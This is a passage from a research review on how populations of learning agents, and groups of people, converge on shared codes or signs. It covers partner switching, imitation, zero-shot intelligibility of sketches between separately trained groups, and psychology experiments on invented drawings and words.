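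Each result in the table shows the success rate before the slash and the conventionality after it, both in per cent. "Fixed roles" means five speakers and five listeners, and "both roles" means ten agents that each speak and listen. In the last column, listeners also learned to imitate speakers.

| Targets (number per scene) | Fixed roles | Both roles | Both roles, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
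| Colours (3) | 97.4 / 5.8 | 99.5 / 76.5 | 99.1 / 93.2 |
| Everyday objects (2) | 97.9 / 1.6 | 99.1 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 94.1 |
| Celebrity faces (10) | 88.5 / 13.8 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 97.4 / 82.7 |
| Everyday scenes (10) | 82.6 / 10.1 | 97.9 / 66.5 | 96.5 / 81.9 |

In the game with everyday objects, fixed-role speakers almost never chose the same symbol, yet listeners who had to deal with all of them still understood them 97.9% of the time. Agents with both roles and imitation used about four symbols for nearly everything they said in this game, while the fixed-role population used about 20. These vocabulary sizes suggest that each of the five speakers may have had four symbols of its own.

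On the faces, the imitating agents needed about 36 symbols. Five separate codes of that size would need 180 symbols, and only 100 were available, so the speakers' codes had to overlap. This overlap probably explains part of the fixed-role agents' lower success there, since a listener can't tell which speaker's meaning applies when they share a symbol.

If listeners can learn several codes because symbols are plentiful, having fewer symbols should force speakers to share a code. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this by varying the number of symbols in the faces task. Fixed-role speakers reached a conventionality of 80.5% with 10 symbols and only 6.1% with 500. But 10 symbols were too few for the task, and even agents that both spoke and listened then succeeded only 76.1% of the time. Scarcity is unlikely to help a dialogue agent, because English has far more than 500 possible messages, enough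 for a different shorthand with every partner.

Agents that both spoke and listened converged whenever they had at least 35 symbols, and extra symbols made no difference. This seems to be because they use the same two networks for speaking and listening. One network turns images into lists of numbers, the other does the same for symbols, and the agent compares the lists to see how well a symbol fits an image. Learning that a partner's symbol goes with a certain face therefore also makes the agent more likely to use that symbol itself.

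The agents with the light and the switch also played both roles, but they kept separate records for each role, and pairs of them were as likely as not to cross their codes. So sharing networks between roles may matter more than alternating roles. Toquebiau and colleagues could have settled this by testing agents that alternate roles but use a separate network for each, but they did not run that test.

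The fixed-role speakers did not converge on a shared code even with more training. When both kinds of population trained on the faces until they succeeded 95% of the time, the imitating agents reached a conventionality of 74% after about 500,000 rounds, while the fixed-role agents reached 16% after about 20 million.

### What imitation adds and costs

In the imitating populations, a listener learns to find the target from the symbol, as before, and also to use the same symbol as the speaker for that target. The imitation loss is $-\log\pi_L(w_S)$, where $w_S$ is the speaker's symbol and $\pi_L(w_S)$ is the probability that the listener would have used it for this target. A weight sets how much this loss counts. The next table shows success and conventionality on the faces, in per cent.

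| Weight on imitation | Both roles | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 88.5 / 13.8 |
| 0.2 | 97.4 / 82.7 | 86.1 / 18.9 |
| 1 | 89.3 / 87.3 | 76.6 / 33.8 |

A small imitation weight is worthwhile for agents that both speak and listen, since it raises conventionality by 14 points and lowers success by only about one point. Raising the weight to 1 is not, because it adds only another 5 points of conventionality and lowers success by 8. In fixed-role populations, a weight of 0.2 adds only 5 points of conventionality, perhaps because the listeners who learn to copy never speak. A weight of 1 adds 20 points but lowers success by 12, and conventionality is still only 33.8%.

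One likely reason imitation hurts performance is that the imitation loss ignores the reward, so a listener also copies symbols that have just misled it. Imitation also shrinks the vocabulary, so the agents can draw fewer distinctions. On the faces, they used about 77 symbols without imitation and 36 with it.

The benefit of imitation goes to newcomers, who learn the code faster. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on the colours until they succeeded 95% of the time, then added a new agent that only listened. The new agent needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95% when the population had not imitated, and fewer than 5,000 when the imitation weight was 1. The population that imitated was more uniform, so a newcomer had fewer symbols to learn and heard each one used more consistently.

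A population with high conventionality has a shared dialect, but an outsider still has to learn it from scratch. The symbols also don't correspond neatly to English words. For faces, one symbol went with young, smiling, blond people and another with older, grey-haired men. A population that started from different random settings would not necessarily use the same symbols for these types, or even distinguish the same types.

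Toquebiau and colleagues also tested how often agents should change partners, which is relevant to designs like Agarwal and colleagues', where each partner stayed for a whole batch. They trained 100 agents on the faces with batches of 1, 10, 100 and 500 rounds. Both success and conventionality fell as the batches grew. Because longer batches also mean fewer updates, the researchers also had pairs stay together for many rounds but learn after each one. Success still fell the longer they stayed together. Frequent switching therefore seems to help apart from allowing more updates, at least when agents are building a code.

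### Listeners that learn only from their own speaker

If random pairing fails because listeners adapt to every speaker, one solution is to restrict which speakers they learn from. Michel and colleagues did this by treating each speaker and listener as two halves of one agent and training the listener only on its own speaker's messages. Speakers still sent messages to other agents' listeners and learned from how well those listeners did. Those listeners did not adapt to the speaker, so if they misread its code, the speaker had to change the code.

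The identity for the listener's loss makes the difference clear. Under ordinary training, listeners reduce the misreading term by learning whatever the speakers say. Under restricted training, listener *j* ends up with the correct reading of its own speaker, $\rho^{*}_j$, and applies it to everyone. For speaker *i* talking to *n* listeners, the average loss becomes

$$H(X\mid M_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{KL}\!\left(\rho^{*}_i(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho^{*}_j(\cdot\mid m)\right)$$

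Each divergence now compares one speaker's usage with another's. It is zero only if the messages that speaker *i* sends would mean the same thing coming from speaker *j*. So the objective directly rewards agreement between speakers, unlike ordinary training with random partners.

In the ring of 20 agents, accuracy between strangers on photographs rose from 5.41% with ordinary training to 96.24% with restricted training. Even agents on opposite sides of the ring, connected only by a chain of neighbours, understood each other about 95% of the time. When the targets were abstract objects with four attributes instead of photographs, accuracy between strangers rose less, from 7.81% to 40.37%, and varied widely between pairs.

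Under ordinary training, strangers' accuracy began to fall after about ten passes through the data, as agents adapted more closely to their neighbours. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore have seen strangers communicate better than they did by the end.

Speakers still worded their messages differently after restricted training. Michel and colleagues scored how similar two speakers' messages for the same photograph were, with 1 for identical strings. Between strangers, the score was 0.22 under ordinary training and 0.37 under restricted training, which is still low for agents that understood each other 96% of the time. The messages could be up to ten symbols long, so much of each one may have been irrelevant to its meaning. Mutual understanding is therefore a better test of a common code than identical wording, provided that the listener has not trained on that speaker.

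### More agents of the same kind

These results don't show that bigger groups agree better, and experiments that varied only group size give little reason to think so. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on everyday objects, with about 100,000 rounds for each agent. Conventionality was 91.2%, 91.6% and 92.0%, respectively, while success fell from 99.0% to 97.4% and 95.9%. Agents that take both roles and imitate can evidently share a code in a very large group, but groups of ten agreed about as well as groups of a thousand.

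In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested how population size affects agents' performance. Their fixed-role agents had to pick a photograph out of 1,024, and the researchers compared single pairs with populations of 10 and 50 pairs. For a fair baseline, they held that a population of ten should beat the best of ten separately trained pairs, because training ten pairs takes about as much computation either way. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

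| Training | Celebrity faces | General photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair, average | 89.00% | 96.09% |
| Single pair, best of ten | 90.73% | 97.55% |
| 10 pairs | 91.06% | 95.78% |
| 50 pairs | 90.69% | 95.29% |
| 10 pairs, with imitation | 91.84% | 96.79% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.82% | 96.70% |

On general photographs, larger groups did slightly worse than the average single pair. On faces, they beat the average pair but barely matched the best one. Imitation helped again, though in a different form. Periodically, the most successful of a few randomly chosen speakers became a teacher, and the others learned to reproduce its messages. With imitation, 50 pairs clearly did better than the best single pair on faces, though not on general photographs. These results show that adding agents doesn't by itself improve communication, but they provide little evidence about whether speakers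 shared a code, because Chaabouni and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement.

Michel and colleagues found that population size affected the regularity of the codes only when listeners could not adapt. They measured regularity by *topographic similarity*, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It is high when similar objects get similar messages, such as "red circle" and "red square". Under ordinary training, it was about 0.30 for populations of 3 and of 20. When listeners could not adapt, it was about 0.10 higher for populations of 20 than for populations of 5. In groups of ten, regularity dropped when listeners had even a 10% chance of learning from another agent's speaker.

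In *To Populate Is To Regulate*, Fitzgerald (2019) trained groups of two, six and ten agents, half speakers and half listeners, and gave each agent four pairings. Fitzgerald then erased their language, kept the part of each network that interprets images, and measured how quickly a speaker and a listener from different groups developed a new code. Agents from groups of six learned faster than those from groups of ten, and both learned faster than agents from isolated pairs. The difference between six and ten may be due to missed partners, which Fitzgerald suggests could affect the outcome. With four pairings, an agent in a group of six could meet all three possible partners, while one in a group of ten had to miss at least one of five. The results are preliminary averages over four test pairs, and because the original codes had been erased, they reflect how the agents interpreted images more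 than how they communicated.

### Fast speakers and slow listeners

The members of these populations learned at the same speed. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* reports experiments in which learning speeds differed. The speaker described an object with four attributes, and the listener had to reconstruct all four. When all agents learned equally fast, adding agents left the agreement between speakers almost unchanged and slightly worsened performance on new objects.

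The researchers then gave each agent its own probability of learning from a game, starting with two speakers and two listeners. When the speakers learned much faster than the listeners, the speakers came to use very similar messages, and their codes were regular and consistent. When the listeners learned much faster, the speakers' messages were less similar and their codes less regular.

A very fast listener learns any code before the speaker next changes, so any code that gives each object its own message, even an odd one, earns full reward. The speakers therefore have no reason to prefer the same code. A very slow listener is nearly a frozen partner, so each speaker has to find the messages that this listener already reads best. Since both speakers face the same listeners, they tend to find the same messages.

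If this account is right, even a few slow partners can make a group agree. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the agent without copies learned from about three times as many batches as each of its partners, which is another reason to want a control for speed there.

Once the researchers drew speeds at random, agreement between speakers rose with population size, from low in groups of two speakers and two listeners to nearly complete in groups with 20 of each. Its variation between runs fell by a factor of ten. The researchers suggest that a larger group is more likely to include a few very slow listeners, who force every speaker towards a simpler code.

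But the large mixed populations never did better than the best group of two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen learning speeds. A larger population may therefore mainly reduce the risk of randomly drawing a bad combination of speeds. If so, a developer who can set the speeds directly would get the same benefit from a few agents with much less computation.

Even with equal speeds, speakers' messages were fairly similar in this game, whereas the fixed-role speakers in Toquebiau and colleagues' study, who named everyday objects, almost never chose the same symbol. The measures differ, since the one used here counts partial matches between strings and theirs counts only identical symbols. The games differ too, and this one had only 256 possible objects. Fixed roles therefore allow a population to split into several codes but don't always cause it to.

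### Replacing listeners one by one or all at once

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) put pressure on a single speaker by repeatedly replacing its listener with an untrained one that knew no code. The speaker described one of 32 coloured shapes with two symbols, and the listener tried to pick it out from five. The researchers replaced the listener after every 6,000 training steps, until the speaker had taught 50 of them. For comparison, another speaker kept the same listener throughout.

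In an initial test, new listeners learned a regular code, with one symbol for colour and one for shape, much faster than scrambled versions of it. A speaker that must repeatedly teach newcomers should therefore drift towards regularity, and this is what happened. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with listener replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. The codes also became easier to teach as replacement went on, and harder to teach without it.

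Li and Bowling expected a group of listeners to strengthen the effect, but found the opposite. They still replaced each listener after 6,000 steps, but staggered the replacements so that newcomers always mixed with experienced listeners. Topographic similarity was 0.57 with two listeners and about 0.56 with ten, and the larger group's codes were harder to teach. When the researchers replaced all the listeners at once, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 in both groups.

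The success rates during training suggest why. Replacing the only listener cut success to 20%, which is chance with five candidates. Replacing one of two listeners cut it to about 55%, and replacing one of ten only to about 82%, because the other nine had already learned the code. The speaker's training included a bonus for varying its messages, which has more influence when rewards are low. A sharp fall in reward therefore led the speaker to drop part of its code and try alternatives, some of which were easier for the new listener to learn. With ten listeners, the speaker still earned high rewards from the other nine, so there was little pressure to change the code.

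A large group of partners can therefore keep a speaker using the code it already has. This is the intended effect of training with many partners when the agent and its partners all start with English. But the same inertia would preserve a shared dialect once most of the group had learned it, and newcomers who arrived one at a time would have to adopt it. So how newcomers arrive matters as well as how many there are, including when the population grows during training, as in the English-language work of Gupta and colleagues.

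Li and Bowling ran each of their main experiments 1,000 times, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even though some are small. But the differences may depend on the training settings. When the researchers halved the speaker's bonus for variety, replacing the listener no longer had a visible effect on how easy the code was to teach.

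## Sketches exchanged between groups that never met

The strangers in Michel and colleagues' ring belonged to one population and were linked by a chain of partners. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, ran a stricter test by pairing agents from groups that had never had contact. The agents communicated by drawing, and those from large groups understood strangers far better than those from small ones. This is the best result for partner populations among experiments in which agents invent their own code, but it may depend on the ability of a drawing to look like what it stands for.

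The task is a referential game. The sender sees a picture and outputs the end points of 20 straight strokes, which a drawing program turns into a sketch. The receiver sees the sketch and ten candidate pictures, one from each class. Kim used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships and frogs). The correct candidate was a different example of the same class as the sender's picture, such as another person's handwritten 7, so the sketch had to convey the class. The algorithm can calculate how moving each stroke would change the receiver's error, so it adjusts the sender directly instead of by trial and error.

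Each agent had a sender network and a receiver network that shared no parameters. In a group of N agents, the program repeatedly drew one sender and one receiver at random and updated both. The group was in effect N speakers and N listeners with fixed roles. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents failed to agree on symbols in this arrangement. For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups with the same network design and pictures but different random seeds.

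### Scoring strangers

Kim calls the ability to communicate with agents from a separate group *zero-shot mutual intelligibility* (ZMI), where "zero-shot" means that the agents have had no practice together. It is a cross-play score averaged over groups. Let $P(a\to b)$ be the share of rounds in which receiver *b* picks the right picture from sender *a*'s sketch. For M groups of N agents,

$$\mathrm{ZMI}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N^2}\sum_{g\neq g'}\;\sum_{a\in g}\;\sum_{b\in g'}P(a\to b)$$

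The formula averages over every pairing of a sender in one group with a receiver in another. Here is an invented example with two groups, A and B, of two agents each. Rows are senders and columns are receivers.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| B2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The average success rate within each group is 0.95. Group B reads group A's sketches with an average of (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.40)/4 = 0.40, and group A reads group B's with 0.60. ZMI is the average of all eight cross-group figures, 0.50. Success can differ between the two directions, as it can for speakers of related human languages.

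With 16 groups, there are 240 ordered pairs of groups. With 256 agents per group, each pair of groups contains 65,536 pairs of agents, so Kim tested random pairs of agents until the average was precise to about 1%.

### When to stop training

Agents in the ring that had never trained together understood each other less well as training went on, so the result of comparing group sizes depends on how long each group trains. Kim rejects two obvious rules for setting the training time. The table shows why, using an arbitrary allowance of 10,000 updates.

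| Group size | Sender–receiver pairs | Updates per pair, if each agent gets 10,000 | Updates per agent, if each pair gets 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If every agent gets the same number of updates, each pair in a large group has little practice together, and the group may still play badly when training ends. If every pair gets the same number of updates, each agent in a large group trains for so long that it may overfit to its own group. Either rule could create a difference between large and small groups that isn't caused by the number of partners.

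Kim instead stopped training each group when its members reached a set accuracy with one another on pictures they had not trained on (95% for MNIST and 60% for CIFAR-10). All groups then played about equally well among themselves, so a difference in how well they played with strangers should reflect the kind of code they had developed.

This seems the fairest of the three rules, but it doesn't hold everything equal. Total training grew roughly in proportion to group size, so each agent needed about the same number of updates in a large group as in a small one. Any particular pair in a group of 256 had therefore trained together only about 1/256 as often as a lone pair. Members of such a group could reach 95% with one another only by succeeding with partners they had rarely met, so the stopping rule was stricter for large groups, which is arguably how the remedy is supposed to work.

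Kim also takes the linear growth as a sign that agents weren't memorising separate habits for each partner, since that should have required more training per agent as the number of partners grew. This inference is reasonable, but the agents could still have learned a moderate number of habits, each shared by part of the group.

Kim repeated the experiment with target accuracies of 80% and 99% on MNIST and 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10, in groups of up to 32. ZMI rose with group size every time, so the choice of target accuracy doesn't explain the results.

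### Scores by group size

Chance is 10% because there are ten candidates. The last column of the table, calculated from Kim's figures, shows the strangers' margin over chance as a share of the margin at which training stopped.

| Pictures | Group size | Mean ZMI | Accuracy at which training stopped | Share of margin kept with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 22.9% | 95% | 15% |
| MNIST | 256 | 89.8% | 95% | 94% |
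| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15.7% | 60% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 46.0% | 60% | 72% |

A group of one, a single sender with a single receiver, developed a mostly private convention. The largest groups lost little accuracy when paired with strangers on MNIST and somewhat more on CIFAR-10. The median for the largest MNIST groups was 97.4%, well above their mean, so a minority of group pairings must have gone badly. The median can exceed the 95% target because training stops when a running average reaches it, and by then the current accuracy is probably higher. ZMI also rose with group size on celebrity faces, where both agents saw the same photograph.

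Several controls make other explanations less likely. When Kim made the sender, the receiver or both more than four times larger but kept a single pair, ZMI barely changed, so larger networks don't give the same benefit as larger groups. ZMI still rose with group size when sketches had 10 or 30 strokes instead of 20, and when there were five candidates instead of ten.

Kim also trained one receiver with many senders, and one sender with many receivers. ZMI rose much more slowly than when there were many of each. Kim concludes that an agent needs varied partners both when it sends and when it receives, which matters for designs like that of Agarwal and colleagues, who gave one questioner three answerers or the reverse. The number of updates may also have affected Kim's results, as it may have in that experiment, since a lone agent that learns from every batch could adapt to its partners' odd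 habits before they dropped them.

### What separate groups had in common

Kim measured how alike two agents were as senders by comparing their sketches of the same picture pixel by pixel, and as receivers by comparing the scores they gave the candidates. As groups grew, members of the same group became less alike on both measures, while members of different groups became more alike. In the largest groups, agents from different groups differed only slightly more than agents from the same group.

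So senders within each large group drew in different styles, and the receivers could cope with that range, much as the fixed-role listeners of Toquebiau and colleagues coped with several sets of symbols. But a new set of symbols has to be learned, whereas these receivers could read sketches by senders they had never met. Kim argues that variety within the group gave them this ability by preventing agents from adapting too closely to one another. The measurements fit that explanation, but the variety could also be a side effect of agents having had less practice with each partner.

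Kim proposes that the groups converged on visual resemblance. To measure it, Kim trained some senders without a receiver, rewarding them only for how similarly an image-recognition network responded to the sketch and the original picture. These senders' sketches served as a reference for a likeness drawn within the 20-stroke limit. The larger the group, the closer its members' sketches came to the reference. Agents whose sketches were closer to the reference also did better with strangers (correlations between distance and ZMI ranged from −0.50 to −0.74).

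The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they pool agents from groups of all sizes. Both resemblance and ZMI rise with group size, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A correlation among agents from groups of the same size would be more informative. An experiment that rewarded or penalised resemblance in groups of a fixed size would show whether resemblance affects ZMI.

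The design didn't require sketches to resemble what they stood for. The receiver reads sketches with one network and candidate pictures with another, so it could learn to associate any scribble with any class. *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021), on which Kim's game builds, showed that drawings can carry an arbitrary code. Mihai and Hare trained a pair of agents to communicate about faces while penalising every sketch that didn't look like one particular picture of a dog. The agents still told each other which face was the target, using small differences between dog-like sketches.

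The groups also shared a network design and training images, and such networks may favour the same strokes for reasons unrelated to whether a person would see a likeness. Using groups with different network designs would be a stricter test of whether what the groups have in common lies in the pictures themselves.

### Why words lack a common point

When symbols are arbitrary, separate groups have no reason to settle on the same code. In the earlier example, there are 24 equally good ways to match the four words to the four birds. If two groups each settle on one at random, the probability that they use the same word for any given bird is one in four. A sender from one group and a receiver from the other will therefore succeed 25% of the time on average, which is no better than chance, however large the groups are. Cope (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation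 Methods*, likewise expects agents with fixed codes to understand strangers only if they happen to have the same code. Cope instead trains agents to agree on a code with a stranger during the task.

Resemblance makes separate groups more likely to choose the same code. Within a group, a vertical stroke for the digit 1 works no better than any other mark, but a second group is much more likely to come up with it independently.

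Other features of a task can also break the tie. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) gave agents five meanings to convey and 17 signals that took five different levels of effort, like the energy a robot uses to move. If some meanings come up more often than others, agents save the most effort by giving the most common meaning the easiest signal, the next most common the next easiest, and so on. Separately trained agents can all arrive at this ordering. The paper's method compares the codes of several trained pairs, finds which signals are interchangeable, and trains new agents not to depend on the choice between them.

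With this method, agents gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.93 when paired with strangers. The score fell to 0.27 when signals cost nothing, and to the chance level of 0.20 when all meanings were equally common. Under ordinary training, agents scored 0.95 with their own partners but 0.24 with strangers, even though signals had costs and some meanings were more common than others. So there may be a common point that ordinary training of a single pair doesn't find. Costs and frequencies also wouldn't lead agents to English, because many English words have similar lengths and frequencies.

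The sounds of human words do have a slight link to their meanings. In *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, Hayakawa and Marian (2023) played pairs of opposites in nine foreign languages to 134 people who spoke only English. For example, people heard the Japanese words "nibui" and "surudoi" and had to say which meant "blunt" and which meant "sharp". They did better than chance in all nine languages. But choosing between two opposites is far easier than recovering a vocabulary from its sounds. Most words fit Pinker and Bloom's 1990 remark, quoted in *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category*, that the only reason to call a dog "dog" is that everyone else does.

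The benefit of large groups in Kim's experiment therefore probably doesn't carry over to agents that invent words. Kim did not train the same groups with symbols, which would have tested this directly. Human usage has to be the common point for dialogue agents.

### Nobody tried to read the sketches

Kim tested the sketches only on other agents, not on people. Judging by eye, Kim describes them as "highly abstract to human observers", even in the largest groups, and suggests that making them readable to people would probably take another mechanism. A ZMI of 90% is thus evidence that the code works beyond the training group, but not that people can follow it.

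Mihai and Hare tested people, but only with sketches from agents trained in single pairs. Six participants tried to pick each sketch's target from ten photographs. When the agents had trained only to succeed at the game, the receiver agent was right 100% of the time and the people 8.3%, which is about chance. When the training also rewarded resemblance, the agent scored 93.3% and the people 38.3%. The participants named the right kind of object more often, 55.6% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only six participants, but the gap between agents and people is too large to be an accident.

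These results suggest caution about using distance to a reference sketch as a measure of readability. Kim made the reference sketches by much the same method that Mihai and Hare used to reward resemblance, and people misread most of the sketches that method produced. An agent could come close to the reference and still draw something most people wouldn't recognise.

Human drawings suggest how well strangers can communicate through resemblance. Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023), in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, asked people to draw one of four similar chairs so that a partner could identify it. Partners had no history together, yet they identified 76% of the first drawings correctly, against a chance level of 25%. As pairs drew the same chairs repeatedly, their drawings became simpler and less like those of other pairs, so human partners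 also develop private habits. Outsiders' accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points over eight rounds when they saw one pair's drawings in order, but by only 5.6 when they saw a mixture from many pairs. The drawings didn't become arbitrary, though, because people tended to keep the parts that best distinguished a chair from the other three.

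## Signs drawn by human pairs and by human communities

Agarwal and colleagues justified partner switching by analogy with human communities, whose members keep to a common language because they talk to many people. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by having people invent signs, some with one fixed partner and some with several partners in turn. The claim that outsiders can guess or learn a community's signs more easily than an isolated pair's is different from the claim that outsiders can read a community's signs without any learning, which would make the signs *transparent*. A dialogue agent's language has to be nearly transparent, because someone who wants to book a table won't study the agent's vocabulary first.

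### A drawing game with one partner or seven

*The fitness and functionality of culturally evolved communication systems* (Fay, Garrod and Roberts, 2008) compared the signs of pairs and communities in a game like Pictionary. One player drew a concept, such as "museum", "Brad Pitt" or "poverty", and a partner tried to identify it. Players could not speak or use letters or numbers. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* (Fay and Ellison, 2013), each person in a community of eight played six games in a row with each of the other seven members, while each isolated pair played all 42 games together.

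Drawings became much simpler in both pairs and communities. One pair first drew "theatre" as a stage with curtains, actors and an audience, and by the sixth game had reduced it to a line and two circles. In one community, the early drawings for "museum" included two people looking at an exhibit, a room with a painting on the wall, a building with a dinosaur inside and a building with a bone next to it. The building with the bone lost detail as it spread from partner to partner. By the time they met their last partner, all but one of the players drew a schematic bone.

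### What newcomers could read

Fay and colleagues then tested the signs on people who had not played. These newcomers learned the communities' signs more easily and decoded them more efficiently, but the signs of isolated pairs brought no such benefit. Two further experiments ruled out the possibility that the communities' signs were merely easier to encode or detect. In a fourth experiment, uninvolved observers were better at identifying what the communities' signs meant than what the pairs' signs meant.

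Fay and Ellison repeated the comparison with 78 newcomers and what appear to be the same drawings, from four communities and sixteen isolated pairs. Each newcomer saw 32 drawings, half from a community and half from an isolated pair. After seeing a drawing for a second and a half, the newcomer chose its meaning from a list of 20 concepts, and the computer showed the right answer. A drawing stayed in the test until the newcomer had identified it three times in a row, so the minimum was three trials. Forty-eight newcomers saw drawings from the first game, and the other 30 saw drawings from game 37. The table gives the average number of trials they needed per drawing.

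| Drawings from | Isolated pairs | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Game 37 | 4.34 | 3.88 |
| Increase | 0.73 | 0.38 |

When newcomers first saw the drawings, they guessed what the early ones meant about equally well for pairs and communities. They did worse on the late drawings from both, but about 1.3 standard deviations better on the communities' than on the pairs'. Newcomers also drew the signs from memory after learning them. They began drawing the communities' late signs almost half a second sooner than the pairs' and reproduced them more accurately.

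These results support the claim that communities make signs that outsiders can guess and learn more easily than signs made by pairs. They also count against the idea that communities keep their signs transparent. The early drawings are comparable to English for a dialogue agent because outsiders understand them best, and both groups moved away from them while still communicating well among themselves. Having seven partners instead of one roughly halved the loss of transparency, measured in extra trials, but did not prevent it.

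Two features of the design make the size of the benefit uncertain. All the community drawings came from only four communities, so testing more newcomers would reveal little about how a fifth community would have turned out. The sampling may also have favoured the communities. In game 37, community members were playing with a new partner for the first time, whereas the isolated pairs had already played 36 games together. Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, point out that members of such communities started with more elaborate and lifelike drawings when they met a new partner, then returned to simpler ones. Part of the communities' advantage might therefore come from people drawing more carefully for someone new. Fay and Ellison report that the late drawings from both groups were about equally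 complex, which makes this explanation less likely. Comparing drawings from the last game would be a better check.

### Why a bone survived

Fay and colleagues attribute the advantage to *residual iconicity*, the resemblance to its subject that a sign keeps after people have simplified it. A bone still suggests a museum, whereas a line and two circles hardly suggest a theatre. In their account, a community starts with many competing signs for each concept and has to agree on one, and this competition favours signs that work well.

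A larger pool helps only if people prefer the clearer signs. Suppose the clarity of each person's first drawing is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If a group of *n* people keeps its clearest drawing, the expected clarity of that drawing is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

If a group adopts its clearest drawing, the expected clarity is 0.67 for a pair and 0.89 for a community of eight. But if the group settles on one of its drawings at random, the expected clarity is 0.5 for a group of any size. These figures are an illustration and do not come from the experiments.

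Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, studied how signs spread in four communities of eight people. They compared a model in which signs spread by chance with models in which people favour certain signs. Together, the models with preferences explained most of the data. In the best-fitting version, people tended to keep using their own sign unless they met a better one.

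Fay and Ellison leave open why people prefer clearer signs. Players who expect to meet more strangers might deliberately choose signs that a wider audience will understand, or they might just keep whatever has worked. Fay and Ellison think earlier experiments and simulations support the second explanation. The difference matters for the analogy because an agent that learns from task reward can keep whatever has worked, but it does not plan for an audience beyond its training partners. A sign's resemblance to its subject is one of the few things that can make it work with a partner who has never seen it, but resemblance stops affecting the reward once every partner has learned the sign.

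### Signs that members know and outsiders guess half the time

The experiment by Caldwell and Smith shows that a group's signs can be far from transparent. Groups of four had to communicate colours with a black pen on white paper. One person drew and the other three tried to name the colour. After each round the drawer left, the most experienced of the other three took over, and a newcomer joined. Nobody taught the newcomers the signs, but they could watch the guesses and hear which were right.

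In one group, the first drawer represented purple by drawing Tinky Winky, a purple character from a children's television programme. The third drawer's version was still recognisable as a simpler copy of the earlier drawings, but it no longer looked specifically like Tinky Winky. Later versions were highly abstract, and the last drawers had joined too late to see the original.

In the seventh round, all three guessers wrote down their answers privately. The most experienced guessers, who had watched two earlier rounds, saw three drawings by a member of their own group. The 16 people in this position named 45 of 48 colours correctly, and none missed more than one. Newcomers to the group, and people guessing the meaning of another group's drawings, were right about half the time. Outsiders found drawings from the third round no easier than drawings from the seventh, so the drawings had lost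 much of their clarity to outsiders within the first few rounds.

An outsider who is right half the time does far better than chance, which is about 9% if all eleven colours on the response cards are equally likely. But the signs were not transparent, even though new members had joined after every round. A steady supply of newcomers was enough to keep the signs learnable, since people were almost perfectly accurate after watching two rounds. Caldwell and Smith had no isolated pairs for comparison, so their results do not show whether communities make clearer signs than pairs do.

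Their observations also complicate the idea of residual iconicity. People could usually see the resemblance in a late drawing once they knew what it meant. That makes a sign easier to remember, but it doesn't mean they could have guessed its meaning beforehand.

### Invented words

Most words, unlike drawings, can't resemble what they stand for. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had 144 Dutch speakers invent a written language, in twelve groups of four and twelve groups of eight. Without using Dutch or any other known language, participants typed labels for scenes in which one of four unfamiliar shapes moved in some direction. A partner read the label and picked the scene from eight candidates. People changed partners every round. Participants had the same amount of interaction overall in both group sizes, but each pair met at least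 four times in a group of four and only twice in a group of eight.

Raviv and colleagues measured how often guesses were right, how similar group members' labels were, how stable the labels were between rounds, and how regular the language was. They measured regularity with a form of topographic similarity, applied to scenes and labels. The difference between two scenes is the difference between their angles of motion divided by 180 degrees, plus 1 if their shapes differ. Two scenes with the same shape moving at 30 and 120 degrees therefore differ by 0.5. The difference between two labels is the smallest number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer label.

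By the end, the languages of the larger groups were more regular than those of the smaller ones, by 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. One member of a large group, for example, wrote "wowo-ik" for a scene in which "wowo" was the shape, "i" meant up and "k" meant right. The larger and smaller groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy, agreement or stability, even though the larger groups had twice as many people to coordinate and each pair had met less often.

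The larger groups also varied less in their results. Some groups of four developed a regular language and others never did, while the groups of eight all improved steadily. Raviv and colleagues attribute the regularity to the variety of labels people encountered. Greater variety in one round predicted a larger gain in regularity in the next. When the analysis also included how often pairs had met, only variety remained a significant predictor. They propose that people can memorise a few labels but have to look for a pattern when there are too many.

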